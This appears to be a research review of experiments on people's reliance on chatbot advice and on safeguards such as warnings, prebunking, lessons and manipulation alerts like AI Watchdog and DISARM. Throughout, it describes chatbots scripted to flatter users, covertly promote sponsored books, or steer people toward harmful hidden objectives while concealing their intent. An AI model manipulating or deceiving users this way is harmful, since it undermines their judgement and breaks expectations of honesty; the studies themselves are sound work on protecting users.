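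Few chatbot experiments have used this analysis. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of how people handle AI errors, and gives sensitivity and bias as the outcome for only one. In that study, Pak and colleagues mixed made-up chatbot answers with correct ones in a difficult quiz.

Researchers disagree about whether prebunking improves people's discernment or just makes them more suspicious. In an early experiment, people played *Bad News*, a game in which they took the role of a misinformation producer, and afterwards rated tweets that used common misinformation techniques as less reliable. People who had become suspicious of all tweets would give the same ratings, so that result alone fits either explanation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite later evidence on both sides. A meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075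 participants found that prebunking improved discernment without causing general distrust. But in five other studies, with 7,286 participants, people who had learned about emotional manipulation got better at identifying it, yet got better at telling true from false only if they were also prompted to think about accuracy.

Both findings can be true if prebunking usually helps but some lessons teach people to spot a tactic that also appears in true messages. A charity's accurate appeal, for example, may be as emotional as a fraudulent one. The meta-analysis is the stronger evidence on whether prebunking makes people more suspicious in general, because it covers many more experiments. But most of this research used static material such as posts and headlines, and an assistant that mixes manipulation with real help may be harder to judge.

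### Why a trial needs good advice

In a trial with only bad advice, the imaginary warning would look like a clear success, because people would resist 50% of the advice instead of 30%. Adding an arm with an honest assistant, or mixing good and bad advice within the same arm, would reveal that the warning also makes people reject more good advice.

Mixing correct and incorrect advice lets researchers estimate each participant's discernment, since each person sees both. But it also changes what participants expect. Someone who catches two errors in the first five answers will probably distrust the sixth, and if half the answers are wrong, participants have good reason to be more suspicious than they would be outside the experiment. A separate arm with an honest assistant avoids this problem. It also suits experiments with a hidden objective, where the assistant pursues one goal throughout the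 conversation and can't easily alternate between honest and dishonest turns. However, each person then meets only one kind of assistant, so researchers can estimate discernment for the group but not for the individual. They also have to make the honest assistant as fluent and forthcoming as the other, or people may respond to the difference in style.

A study that reports only a combined score for following right advice and overriding wrong advice can mislead, even if it includes plenty of good advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether explanations help people do both, which is called appropriate reliance. Some participants saw a single recommendation, and others saw it broken down by type of input. Explanations raised the combined score by 2.1 percentage points with the single recommendation and 3.8 with the breakdown. But participants overrode wrong advice about equally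 often with explanations (37.7%) and without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the gain as better discernment. If the assistant is right often enough, the combined score rises when people follow all advice more often, whether it is right or wrong.

### Decisions without a right answer

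Researchers can't score a decision to change careers or reconcile with a sister as correct or incorrect. Ibrahim and colleagues note that overreliance is harder to detect in life choices and ethical judgements, and that it may matter more there because it can shape a person's identity and autonomy.

Researchers can still measure belief shift, as in the experiments on policy and investment described earlier, although it doesn't show whether people were right to change their minds. Randomly assigning the assistant's goal helps a little. If an assistant steers half the participants towards fund A and half towards fund B, and each group ends up favouring the fund it was steered towards, then the choice depended on something unrelated to the funds' merits. The result still wouldn't show which individuals chose badly.

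Choices with money can't settle this either, because a person may stake a bonus on a bad idea as well as a good one. The sums are also small, and people may be more careless with a few pounds than with their savings.

The most realistic measure is what people go on to do in their own lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this kind by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. In eight of the nine arms, they discussed a personal matter about health, careers or relationships. These arms varied whether the model had instructions based on psychological therapies, whether it gave concrete or general advice, and whether it had access to personal details. The control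 group, in the ninth arm, talked about their hobbies.

Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and answered questions about what they had done. In the advice arms, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. Access to personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, and none of the other variations had a reliable effect. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. Results were similar in a larger version of the trial, with 6,474 participants. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that up to 79% followed the advice, and more than 60% did so when the stakes were high.

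These figures don't show widespread gullibility. In the control arm, 59.5% of participants also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, although they had only discussed hobbies. The 16-point difference is hard to interpret because the two groups were reporting on different advice, and trying a new recipe may be easier than confronting a manager. Some people in the advice arms had probably been planning to do what the model suggested anyway. All the figures are based on participants' own reports of what they did.

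The advice was also mostly sound. A second model screened each reply before the participant saw it and had any that looked harmful regenerated. When the researchers later checked the flagged replies, they found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of everything the model had written. So the trial shows that people tend to follow mostly sound advice, which in the terms used here is compliance but not overreliance. To test whether people follow unsound advice as readily, researchers would have to vary the quality of the advice, which is ethically difficult with real problems. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues that did this with moral advice. People seldom adopted the advice when its justification was bad.

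Luettgau and colleagues also measured well-being, which is a sensible way to judge decisions that have no right answer. People who had received personal advice felt worse for a while than those who had chatted about hobbies, perhaps because they had spent 20 minutes thinking about a problem. After two to three weeks, the groups did not differ. The advice may still have helped, because one conversation is unlikely to change someone's general well-being within three weeks, and a good career decision may make life harder at first. A measure tied to the problem itself, such as whether a conflict with a manager had eased, would be more likely to detect a benefit. The control group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how either conversation compared with having none.

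### Asking people what they thought of the advice

Almost every study asks participants how good the advice was and how much they trusted it. These answers are easy to collect but predict poorly what people did. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice was 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

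Sycophancy pushes errors in a consistent direction, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. This makes weak correlation harder to tolerate than it would be if the errors were random. They ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where users vote on who is to blame. The researchers chose disputes in which the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

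People who got the flattering reply were more convinced that they were in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 in the live conversations. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one.

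Yet people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In the 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues add that people described the flattering and the critical model as objective or unbiased about equally often. Researchers who judged a safeguard against sycophancy by user satisfaction would have rejected it because it reduced the flattery users preferred.

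Trust ratings were also a poor guide to influence. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. Those told that an AI system wrote it trusted the source less, but the researchers found no sign that the flattery influenced them any less. A safeguard that lowers people's stated trust may therefore not change their judgement.

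For the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict stands in for the right answer, and people who read the flattering reply moved away from it. The live conversations have no such benchmark. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Some participants had presumably behaved well, so the critical model was not an honest assistant. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of unearned blame. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline and explain that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval.

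### What logs can add

Final answers and ratings are collected after the conversation ends, and neither shows how a person reached a decision. Blanchard and colleagues separate three steps that studies tend to treat as one: scepticism (the user realises that an answer may need checking), verification (they check it) and reliance (the answer affects what they decide). Nearly all the studies in their review measured reliance, but few measured the other two. As a result, when a safeguard fails, researchers don't know whether people ignored it or took it seriously but checked badly, and these failures need different remedies.

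Logs of what people do on screen can fill part of this gap. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 77 participants to use a chatbot to complete a quiz that involved ranking survival items, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers planted plausible false information in the chatbot's answers and measured overreliance by how much of it ended up in the participants' work. While the participants worked, a browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, pauses of three seconds or more and switches to other windows. The researchers used a computer to group similar stretches of activity and found five behaviour patterns linked to overreliance.

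People who let few errors through read the task carefully before they began, and often edited text after pasting it. Those who let many through tended to skip the initial reading, copy whole sections and return to the chatbot's answers repeatedly. Some of them hesitated over a false claim and asked the chatbot follow-up questions about it, but then accepted it. A researcher who counted follow-up questions as a sign of healthy scepticism would have misjudged these people, and one who looked only at the finished work would have missed their doubts.

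These patterns are correlations. Careful readers may be better at the tasks for other reasons, in which case getting careless readers to slow down might not help. The participants came from two universities, were 22 years old on average and worked against the clock. They were told to use the chatbot and that their pay could be cut if they didn't take the experiment seriously, which may have encouraged copying. Copying a whole section is also sensible when the assistant is reliable. Before building a safeguard that intervenes when a user pastes too much, researchers would need to record the same behaviour with an assistant that gives good answers and check whether the people who copy from it are making a mistake.

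## Do general warnings and lessons protect users?

A company can print a disclaimer under a chatbot's text box, a researcher can show people a warning before a conversation, and a school can teach a lesson weeks ahead. These safeguards don't depend on detecting anything in a particular message, so they are cheap to provide and can be used with any assistant. But they don't show which sentence is wrong, so users have to apply general knowledge to the specific advice they receive.

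### How they might work

A warning may help people notice that someone is trying to persuade them. According to Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994), people who recognise a persuasion attempt resist it more, for example by thinking of counterarguments.

Prebunking prepares people to resist misleading claims before they encounter them. The psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961 that a weakened attack on a belief prepares people for a stronger one, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. His theory combines threat, which means realising that one's view is open to attack, with practice in refuting the attack in advance. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, applies this to chatbots, arguing that telling students that models make things up protects them less than letting them be fooled by a model in a guided lesson. He describes the idea as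 untested for AI and says the short videos and games used against misinformation may be too brief for this purpose.

A reminder to check works by drawing attention to accuracy. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* proposes that people often share false news because they aren't thinking about accuracy at the time. In a series of experiments, people who first rated the accuracy of one neutral headline then shared relatively less false news. But a reminder adds no knowledge, so it can't help someone who is unable to spot the error. It also depends on the reader paying attention. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* covers 20 such experiments, eight of which included attention checks. In those eight, the prompts had no significant effect on the one-third of participants who failed most of the checks.

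### Warnings about motives

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning in two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans. The paper is dated September 2026 and has not yet been peer reviewed. Just before a conversation with a model, some participants read that language models are not always accurate or balanced, can have other motives, and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", while the control group read no warning. Everyone then talked for at least three exchanges to a model instructed to shift their view, usually away from the side they had started on. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty, with Grok 4.5.

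The warning reduced belief change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5). The raw reduction was 2.06 points on a 100-point scale (0.73 to 3.40). That is about a quarter of the control group's average shift of 8.42 points, although a 48.1% reduction would be about half.

The two figures differ because Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic or style of argument and then pooled the percentages. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a warning cuts the shift on one topic from 4 points to 1 and on another from 16 to 14. The reductions are 75% and 12.5%, which average about 44%, but the average shift falls only from 10 points to 7.5, or 25%. The topics also carry different weights in the two calculations, and the control group's average is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.50 to 16.34 points. "About half" is a fair summary of the typical proportional effect, but the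 change in people's opinions was small.

The raw comparison may also understate the protection. The model argued against most people's starting position, so some of the movement may be a drift back from an extreme first answer, which would have happened without any persuasion. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the actual persuasion.

In the second experiment, another group read the general warning and also learned which side the model would argue for. This specific warning reduced belief change by 3.50 points and the general one by 3.23, with no detectable difference between them. Each estimate is uncertain by more than 3 points in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. People who read the general warning may also have guessed that it applied to the chatbot they were about to use, because it appeared right before the conversation. The same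 text might have less effect as a permanent notice. If the general warning does work as well, it is more practical, because anyone can issue it, while a specific warning requires someone who knows the hidden objective and is willing to reveal it.

The warning lowered participants' trust in generative AI by 0.83 points out of 100, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people against political persuasion in particular. This is weak evidence, because someone can trust AI in general as much as before and still discount a sound answer after reading the warning. Nobody in either experiment talked to an honest assistant. Suppose one political conversation in 20 is steered and the warning halves every assistant's influence. It would then reduce the influence of honest assistants in 19 conversations for each steered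 one. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether warnings can reduce the influence of manipulative AI while preserving the benefit of accurate AI. They also point out that their political questions have reasonable arguments on both sides, so a smaller belief shift doesn't show that people judged better.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) provides independent support and helps show what a warning has to contain. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure. A second group saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, on a card before the chat and on a banner during it. A third group saw the same label, but their card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide that it was trying to persuade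 them.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without any disclosure, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the instructions added. The label probably failed because participants already knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot. In every group, including the one without a label, 98 to 99% knew this. The finding raises doubts about how well the EU's AI Act protects users from persuasion by requiring providers, since 2 August 2026, to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. People who had seen the instructions were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them and reported more counterarguing, as the persuasion knowledge model predicts.

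Both cards appeared at the same moment, so only their content can explain the difference, but the experiment can't show which part of the content mattered. Learning that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal may have put people off more than the goal itself. The chatbot also had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence, so some of what people resisted may have been true. Such a disclosure works only if the operator is honest about the instructions, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

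Knowing the chatbot's motive was less useful to people in a shopping study. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive afterwards. The researchers had secretly picked a random fifth of the catalogue to be sponsored. When people used an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. When they used a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. The figure was still 55.5% when the researchers warned people beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products and put a "Sponsored" label on each. The drop of 5.7 points was not statistically significant, but the published standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1.

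One possible reason is that these shoppers had no opinion to defend. A supporter of the death penalty can answer a chatbot's arguments against it, but a shopper who wants a good thriller may have no reason to turn down the one on offer. Choosing a sponsored book wasn't necessarily a mistake either, because the researchers had picked those books at random. But the warned shoppers don't seem to have fully taken in the warning. After the researchers revealed the study's purpose and which books were sponsored, the share of people who preferred their book to a dollar in cash fell by about 5 percentage points, and it fell just as much among those who had already seen the warning and labels.

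### Disclaimers about mistakes

The most common chatbot warning is about errors, not motives. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested this warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, explaining why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. For half the students, the feedback included the prominent warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

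Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). That interval is too wide to support the paper's title. Given the 15.3% rate without the warning, the ends of the interval correspond to rates of about 8% and 32% with it. The warning could therefore have halved the influence of the advice, which is roughly the proportional effect that Orchinik and Rand report, or doubled it.

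The warning also had little room to reduce the students' reliance on the advice, because they gave it about half the weight that people gave to advisers in earlier research. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already nearly as low as it could go. Both groups committed to a diagnosis before seeing the advice, a form of cognitive forcing that may have contributed to the low reliance.

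Timing probably doesn't explain why the result differed from the political experiments, because the disclaimer appeared with the advice, at least as close to the decision as Orchinik and Rand's warning. The wording is a more likely explanation. The disclaimer was ChatGPT's standard notice, and students who used ChatGPT, including those in the group without the warning, had probably seen it many times.

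The kind of threat probably matters as well. People who learn that a chatbot has a motive can discount whatever it argues for, while people who learn only that it sometimes makes mistakes have to check its answers, because they don't know which ones to doubt. Checking could hardly have helped in this trial, because the researchers deliberately wrote each case to fit both diagnoses. For the same reason, the trial can't show whether the disclaimer helps people tell good advice from bad. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the threat, researchers would need to test an error disclaimer and a warning about motives on the same task, with both a biased assistant and a merely fallible one, which none of these teams did.

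In their review of how people handle AI errors, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the safeguards they cover. They cite work by Spearing and colleagues in which an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims. In Orchinik and Rand's study, that influence fell but general trust did not. Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in telling users where a system tends to fail. In an older study by Cabrera and colleagues, such descriptions helped users catch errors in three kinds of task.

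Urging people to be suspicious can backfire. TRR 318, a research centre at Paderborn University, summarises experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with help from an AI system whose advice got worse during the task. Calls for scepticism did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

### Short lessons

A lesson can do more than a warning because it is long enough to explain how models work or teach a routine for checking them. *Think First, Verify Always* (Aydin, 2025) tested a three-minute lesson that taught people to form their own view before turning to the AI, then confirm important information through independent sources. In May 2025, 76 Americans took this lesson and 75 took an equally long one on passwords, backups and software updates. On an 18-question test immediately afterwards, the group taught the routine got 65.3% right and the other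 group got 57.4%.

This result shows that people can absorb a short lesson, but it gives little evidence of how they would fare with an assistant, because nobody in the trial talked to one. Participants answered questions about what to do in situations such as receiving a suspicious email. For questions without a clear right answer, Aydin's scoring rubric gave credit for applying the principles taught in the lesson, which gave an advantage to the group that had just heard them.

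The test covered five domains, and the difference was statistically significant in only two, integrity (whether information is authentic, *p* = .001) and ethical responsibility (*p* = .046). A difference usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than one time in 20 (*p* < .05). After a standard correction for testing five domains, only integrity would remain significant. Aydin also reports that trained participants were "significantly less likely" to support monitoring employees' emails (22.4% against 32.0%), but with groups of this size, chance alone would produce such a gap almost one time in five.

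Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. Their lesson is a game in which the player acts as a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate model answers, and choose whichever of two replies would earn more reward. They also write persuasive messages and see how a model uses emotional appeals and personal details. The control group watched a video on the history of AI. The 274 participants then used a live persuasive chatbot, which asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a reason, or recommended hotels.

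The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the game (odds ratio 0.58, 95% interval 0.34 to 0.99). If half the control group had been persuaded, about 37% of the players would have been. The interval almost reaches 1, so the true effect could be very small. Persuasion also fell in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal, where giving is not a mistake. Among those who paid, players gave more to the charity than the control group did ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43.18 against $60.82), which Fan and colleagues read as a sign of discernment. But the game changed who paid, so the groups in this comparison are no longer alike.

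Lessons look worse when studies also test how people respond to correct advice. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Four answers were right and four were wrong. About half the pupils had first read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. These pupils accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1%, a statistically significant difference. Their acceptance rate was about 14.5 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 25 points in the control group.

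With 36 participants, these figures are rough. Puppart and Aru also excluded five people for reading the lesson too quickly, which may have left that group with more diligent pupils. Still, the trials in which warnings and lessons looked most successful included no sound advice, so they could not show whether these safeguards led people to reject it by mistake.

A lesson can also work by changing what the assistant writes. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, taught people about AI and how to write prompts, then had them solve a ranking problem with a model. When users put their own mistakes into the conversation, the model tended to repeat them, which worsened its feedback and the users' final answers. After the lesson, the model copied users' wrong rankings less often and gave better advice, but users' errors still appeared in its answers.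 Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that lessons alone may not be enough and that the systems have to change.

### Prebunking in other media

Researchers have tested prebunking for much longer against misleading posts and headlines. In one field experiment that Komissarov describes, researchers used YouTube ads to show about 5.4 million users a 90-second video on manipulation techniques, at roughly five cents a view. Viewers became better at identifying manipulative content.

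The dispute over whether prebunking also improves discernment is partly about who ran the experiments. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 33 experiments mentioned earlier (with 37,025 participants, not the 37,075 that Poonsiriwong and colleagues give) and found that both games and videos improved discernment. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, explains that the reanalysis was a response to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's conclusion that prebunking only made people more sceptical in general, which a second team also found in data it had collected independently. The 33 experiments, by contrast, come from proponents of prebunking. That doesn't make their results wrong, and 33 is a large number of experiments, but a large replication by outsiders would be more convincing.

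*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, another meta-analysis, found that prebunking slightly improved people's discernment in what they intended to share (by 0.18 standard deviations). Prebunking also made them slightly more willing to share accurate information (by 0.09), which offers some reassurance that it doesn't simply make people suspicious of everything.

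In the five studies described earlier, lessons on emotional manipulation improved judgements of truth only when combined with an accuracy prompt. This suggests that recognising a tactic and asking whether a claim is true are separate steps, so a lesson for chatbot users may also need a reminder to consider accuracy.

Little is known about how well any of this carries over to chatbots. Unlike a headline, a chatbot can answer each of a sceptical reader's objections. Komissarov adds that prebunking was designed to protect beliefs people already hold, whereas chatbot users need a new skill, knowing when to trust an answer. The direct evidence so far is not encouraging. Poonsiriwong and colleagues briefed two groups on manipulative patterns in advance, and neither complied significantly less with an assistant that steered users.

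### How long does protection last?

Orchinik and Rand, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, Fan and colleagues and Aydin all measured their outcomes in the same session as the warning or lesson. Their results therefore don't show whether anyone was still protected a week later. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier studies in which a conversation with a chatbot changed people's attitudes for weeks, so the persuasion can last well beyond the session.

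The protection from a lesson can fade as people forget it, and a refresher may restore it. Repeated warnings can become less effective because people get used to them and stop reading, a process called habituation, and showing them more often makes this worse. The evidence on habituation comes mainly from computer security. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that users pay less attention to repeated security warnings over time, and that varying a warning's appearance slows the decline. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect of their disclosure may weaken in the same way.

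Users probably habituate to a warning faster when it is usually wrong. In the persuasion experiments, every participant who read a warning then used an assistant that was trying to persuade them. On an ordinary chatbot, most conversations have no hidden objective, so users would soon learn that nothing bad follows the warning. A single-session trial is therefore likely to overstate how well the same text would work as a permanent notice. Showing it only before high-stakes conversations, such as those about investments or elections, might preserve its effect for longer, but none of these studies tested that.

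## Do safeguards inside the conversation protect users?

Some safeguards apply to a particular message or decision, unlike a general warning. Examples include an alert beside a suspect reply, a required pause before accepting a recommendation, and a link to the source of a claim. These safeguards can direct attention to where a mistake is likely, but only if a person or software has identified where that is.

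Early research used one-shot decisions, in which a person sees a case, gets one recommendation and answers. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested cognitive forcing on decisions about nutrition. They made people commit to a judgement before seeing the recommendation, or held back information. This reduced automatic acceptance more reliably than explaining the recommendation did. In five studies with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the task alone. For example, a person can quickly check a route drawn through a maze, but checking a paragraph about why the route is right may take longer than solving the maze.

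Forcing has not always worked in later research. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, such people are also more likely to overrely on AI, so forcing may be less effective for the people who need it more.

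### A watchdog beside the chat

In a conversation, bad advice comes mixed with useful help, and a safeguard may have to interrupt many times. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested alerts in this setting in a preregistered experiment published in August 2026. They assigned 150 Americans to five groups of 30. Each participant spent 15 turns planning a week in Paris with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, then 13 turns using it to research the pros and cons of social media for a work presentation.

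Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies contained scripted manipulation. In one, it called a hotel "a boutique gem" and gave the alternative one plain sentence, although the favoured hotel had lower Google ratings and cost more. In others, it complimented the participant before making a suggestion, claimed to have memories, introduced a topic the participant had not raised, or encouraged the participant to put client names in the presentation. After each of these replies, the participant accepted or declined a suggestion or chose between two named options. The researchers defined compliance as the share of these decisions that matched what the chatbot had steered the participant towards.

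AI Watchdog, the tool under test, was a cartoon dog that sat beside the chat. A separate language model classified each reply, and when it detected manipulation, the dog barked and the screen displayed the suspected tactic with a question inviting the participant to reconsider. In one arm participants could dismiss the alert, and in another they had to write a response before continuing. Participants in two other arms received no alerts but read a briefing on the five tactics beforehand, and in one of these arms they also wrote an example of a manipulative message. The control group had no safeguard.

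| Arm | Compliance | Manipulative replies that participants flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and written example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alert, dismissable | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alert, written response required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable alert significantly reduced compliance compared with the control group, by 18 percentage points (*p* = .004 after correction for multiple comparisons). However, no safeguard significantly changed flagging, which was the preregistered primary outcome.

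### Did forcing make the alert worse?

The data in the table are too uncertain to show that requiring a written response made the alert less effective. The two alert arms differed by 9.3 points, with a 95% interval of about −1 to 20, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The forced alert and control groups differed by 8.7 points, with an interval from just below zero to about 18. The forced alert may therefore have worked as well as the dismissable one, or hardly at all. It did not differ significantly from either the dismissable alert or the control group. The dismissable alert did differ significantly from the control group, but that is not evidence that the two alerts differed from each other.

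Unlike in Buçinca and colleagues' version of forcing, participants in this study wrote their response after reading the chatbot's recommendation, so they never had to form an independent view first. They could also get past the block by typing a single word, because the researchers set no minimum length.

The number of interruptions may also have mattered. Based on the published error counts, participants in the forced arm would have received about 13 alerts in 28 turns, so they had to stop and write after nearly every second reply. A tool that asked for a written response only before a large purchase would be a very different safeguard.

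Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing may have used up attention participants needed to examine the message, or that it led them to justify a choice they already favoured. They didn't measure attention or mental effort, so both explanations are untested.

### Resisting without noticing

Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative. The median flagging rate was 0% in every arm, and 80% of participants flagged none of the ten scripted replies. People who received dismissable alerts resisted more often but did not report noticing more manipulation.

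Flagging is an imperfect measure of noticing, because participants may have seen no point in flagging a message once the dog had barked at it. The ratings they gave afterwards are harder to explain this way. When participants rated how present manipulative patterns had been on a scale from 1 to 7, the group with dismissable alerts averaged 3.12 and the control group 3.51, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps the alerts made people hesitate without convincing them that anything was wrong. Or perhaps people didn't know what the researchers meant by "dark patterns", since nobody in the alert arms had read the briefing.

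If the alerts only made people hesitate, people may have rejected good suggestions as well. The researchers counted accepting a suggestion after a compliment as compliance, even though doing so is not necessarily a mistake. The hotel choice is better evidence that decisions improved, because one hotel had worse ratings and a higher price. Half the control group chose that hotel, compared with 13% of the group with dismissable alerts, or about 15 people against 4. But someone who had stopped trusting the chatbot would also have picked the other hotel, and no arm had an honest assistant to test for this. The tasks did include choices after neutral replies, so comparing those choices across arms would be a partial check.

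### Telling people what the assistant wants

Smith and colleagues tested a much more explicit alert in a study published in October 2026. Two groups talked to the same agent, which had a harmful hidden objective. For example, if someone asked about managing money, the agent might nudge them towards high-risk decisions. One of the groups used the researchers' interface, DISARM.

After the chatbot's third reply, participants saw a notice in the middle of the screen warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and naming the kind of pressure it had just used (emotional, cognitive or social). After a short tutorial, a small tag appeared under each manipulative reply. Participants could open the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, how it might influence the reader and the hidden incentive behind it. A summary also showed how many replies had been manipulative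 and what a healthier assistant would have done.

Smith and colleagues report that DISARM reduced movement towards the harmful belief by 78%. On a 100-point scale, the 250 people without DISARM moved 15.30 points towards the belief, and the 238 people with it moved 3.30 points. After adjustment for the topic of conversation, the difference was 12.1 points, with a 95% interval from 7.9 to 16.3.

DISARM displayed the agent's own plan for each reply, so it did not have to detect anything. An outside company's browser extension would have only the text, and the team's attempt at a text classifier had failed. The result therefore shows how much people can benefit from nearly complete information about what an agent is trying to do, but not how much they would benefit from a tool that had to infer this from the text. The company that runs a chatbot could give users this information if its model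 planned in a readable form, but a company that had set the hidden objective itself would have little reason to do so.

Other features of the design may have contributed to the effect. The control group had no interruption or tutorial, so some of the protection could come from having to stop and pay attention. People who had just read that the agent was pushing them towards a belief may also have kept their final rating down to avoid looking gullible. Because everyone with DISARM received the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

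This study had no honest-assistant arm either, but one result suggests that some distrust may have spread to other AI assistants. After the researchers told everyone about the hidden incentive, DISARM users' belief that AI assistants in general have users' best interests in mind had fallen about 0.32 standard deviations more than the control group's. Changes in three other general attitudes to AI did not differ detectably between the groups. It is unknown whether DISARM users would reject sound advice from the next assistant.

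Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent. About 40% of the messages, such as "Ok thank you, that could be helpful", contained no pushback. In 28%, users argued with the content of the advice, for example by saying that it didn't suit their circumstances, and in only 4.6% did they challenge the agent's motives. People who pushed back less tended to move further towards the agent's objective (a correlation of 0.28), but this may be because people who are hard to persuade argue more, so telling users to argue would not necessarily protect them.

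### How the two studies compare

Both experiments found that alerts during a conversation reduced the influence of a manipulative chatbot, but they tested different alerts under different conditions. The table uses AI Watchdog's dismissable version.

| | AI Watchdog | DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | 30 with alerts, 30 without | 238 with alerts, 250 without |
| Outcome | Share of steered decisions that went the chatbot's way | Belief shift towards the hidden objective |
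| Result without and with alerts | 71.7% and 53.7% | 15.3 and 3.3 points |
| Source of the alerts | A classifier that agreed with the script on about 80% of replies | The agent's own plan |
| Content of the alerts | Suspected tactic and a question | Tactic, exact phrase, explanation and hidden incentive |
| Reported awareness | No detectable change | Users rated the advice as more biased |
| Honest-assistant arm | None | None |

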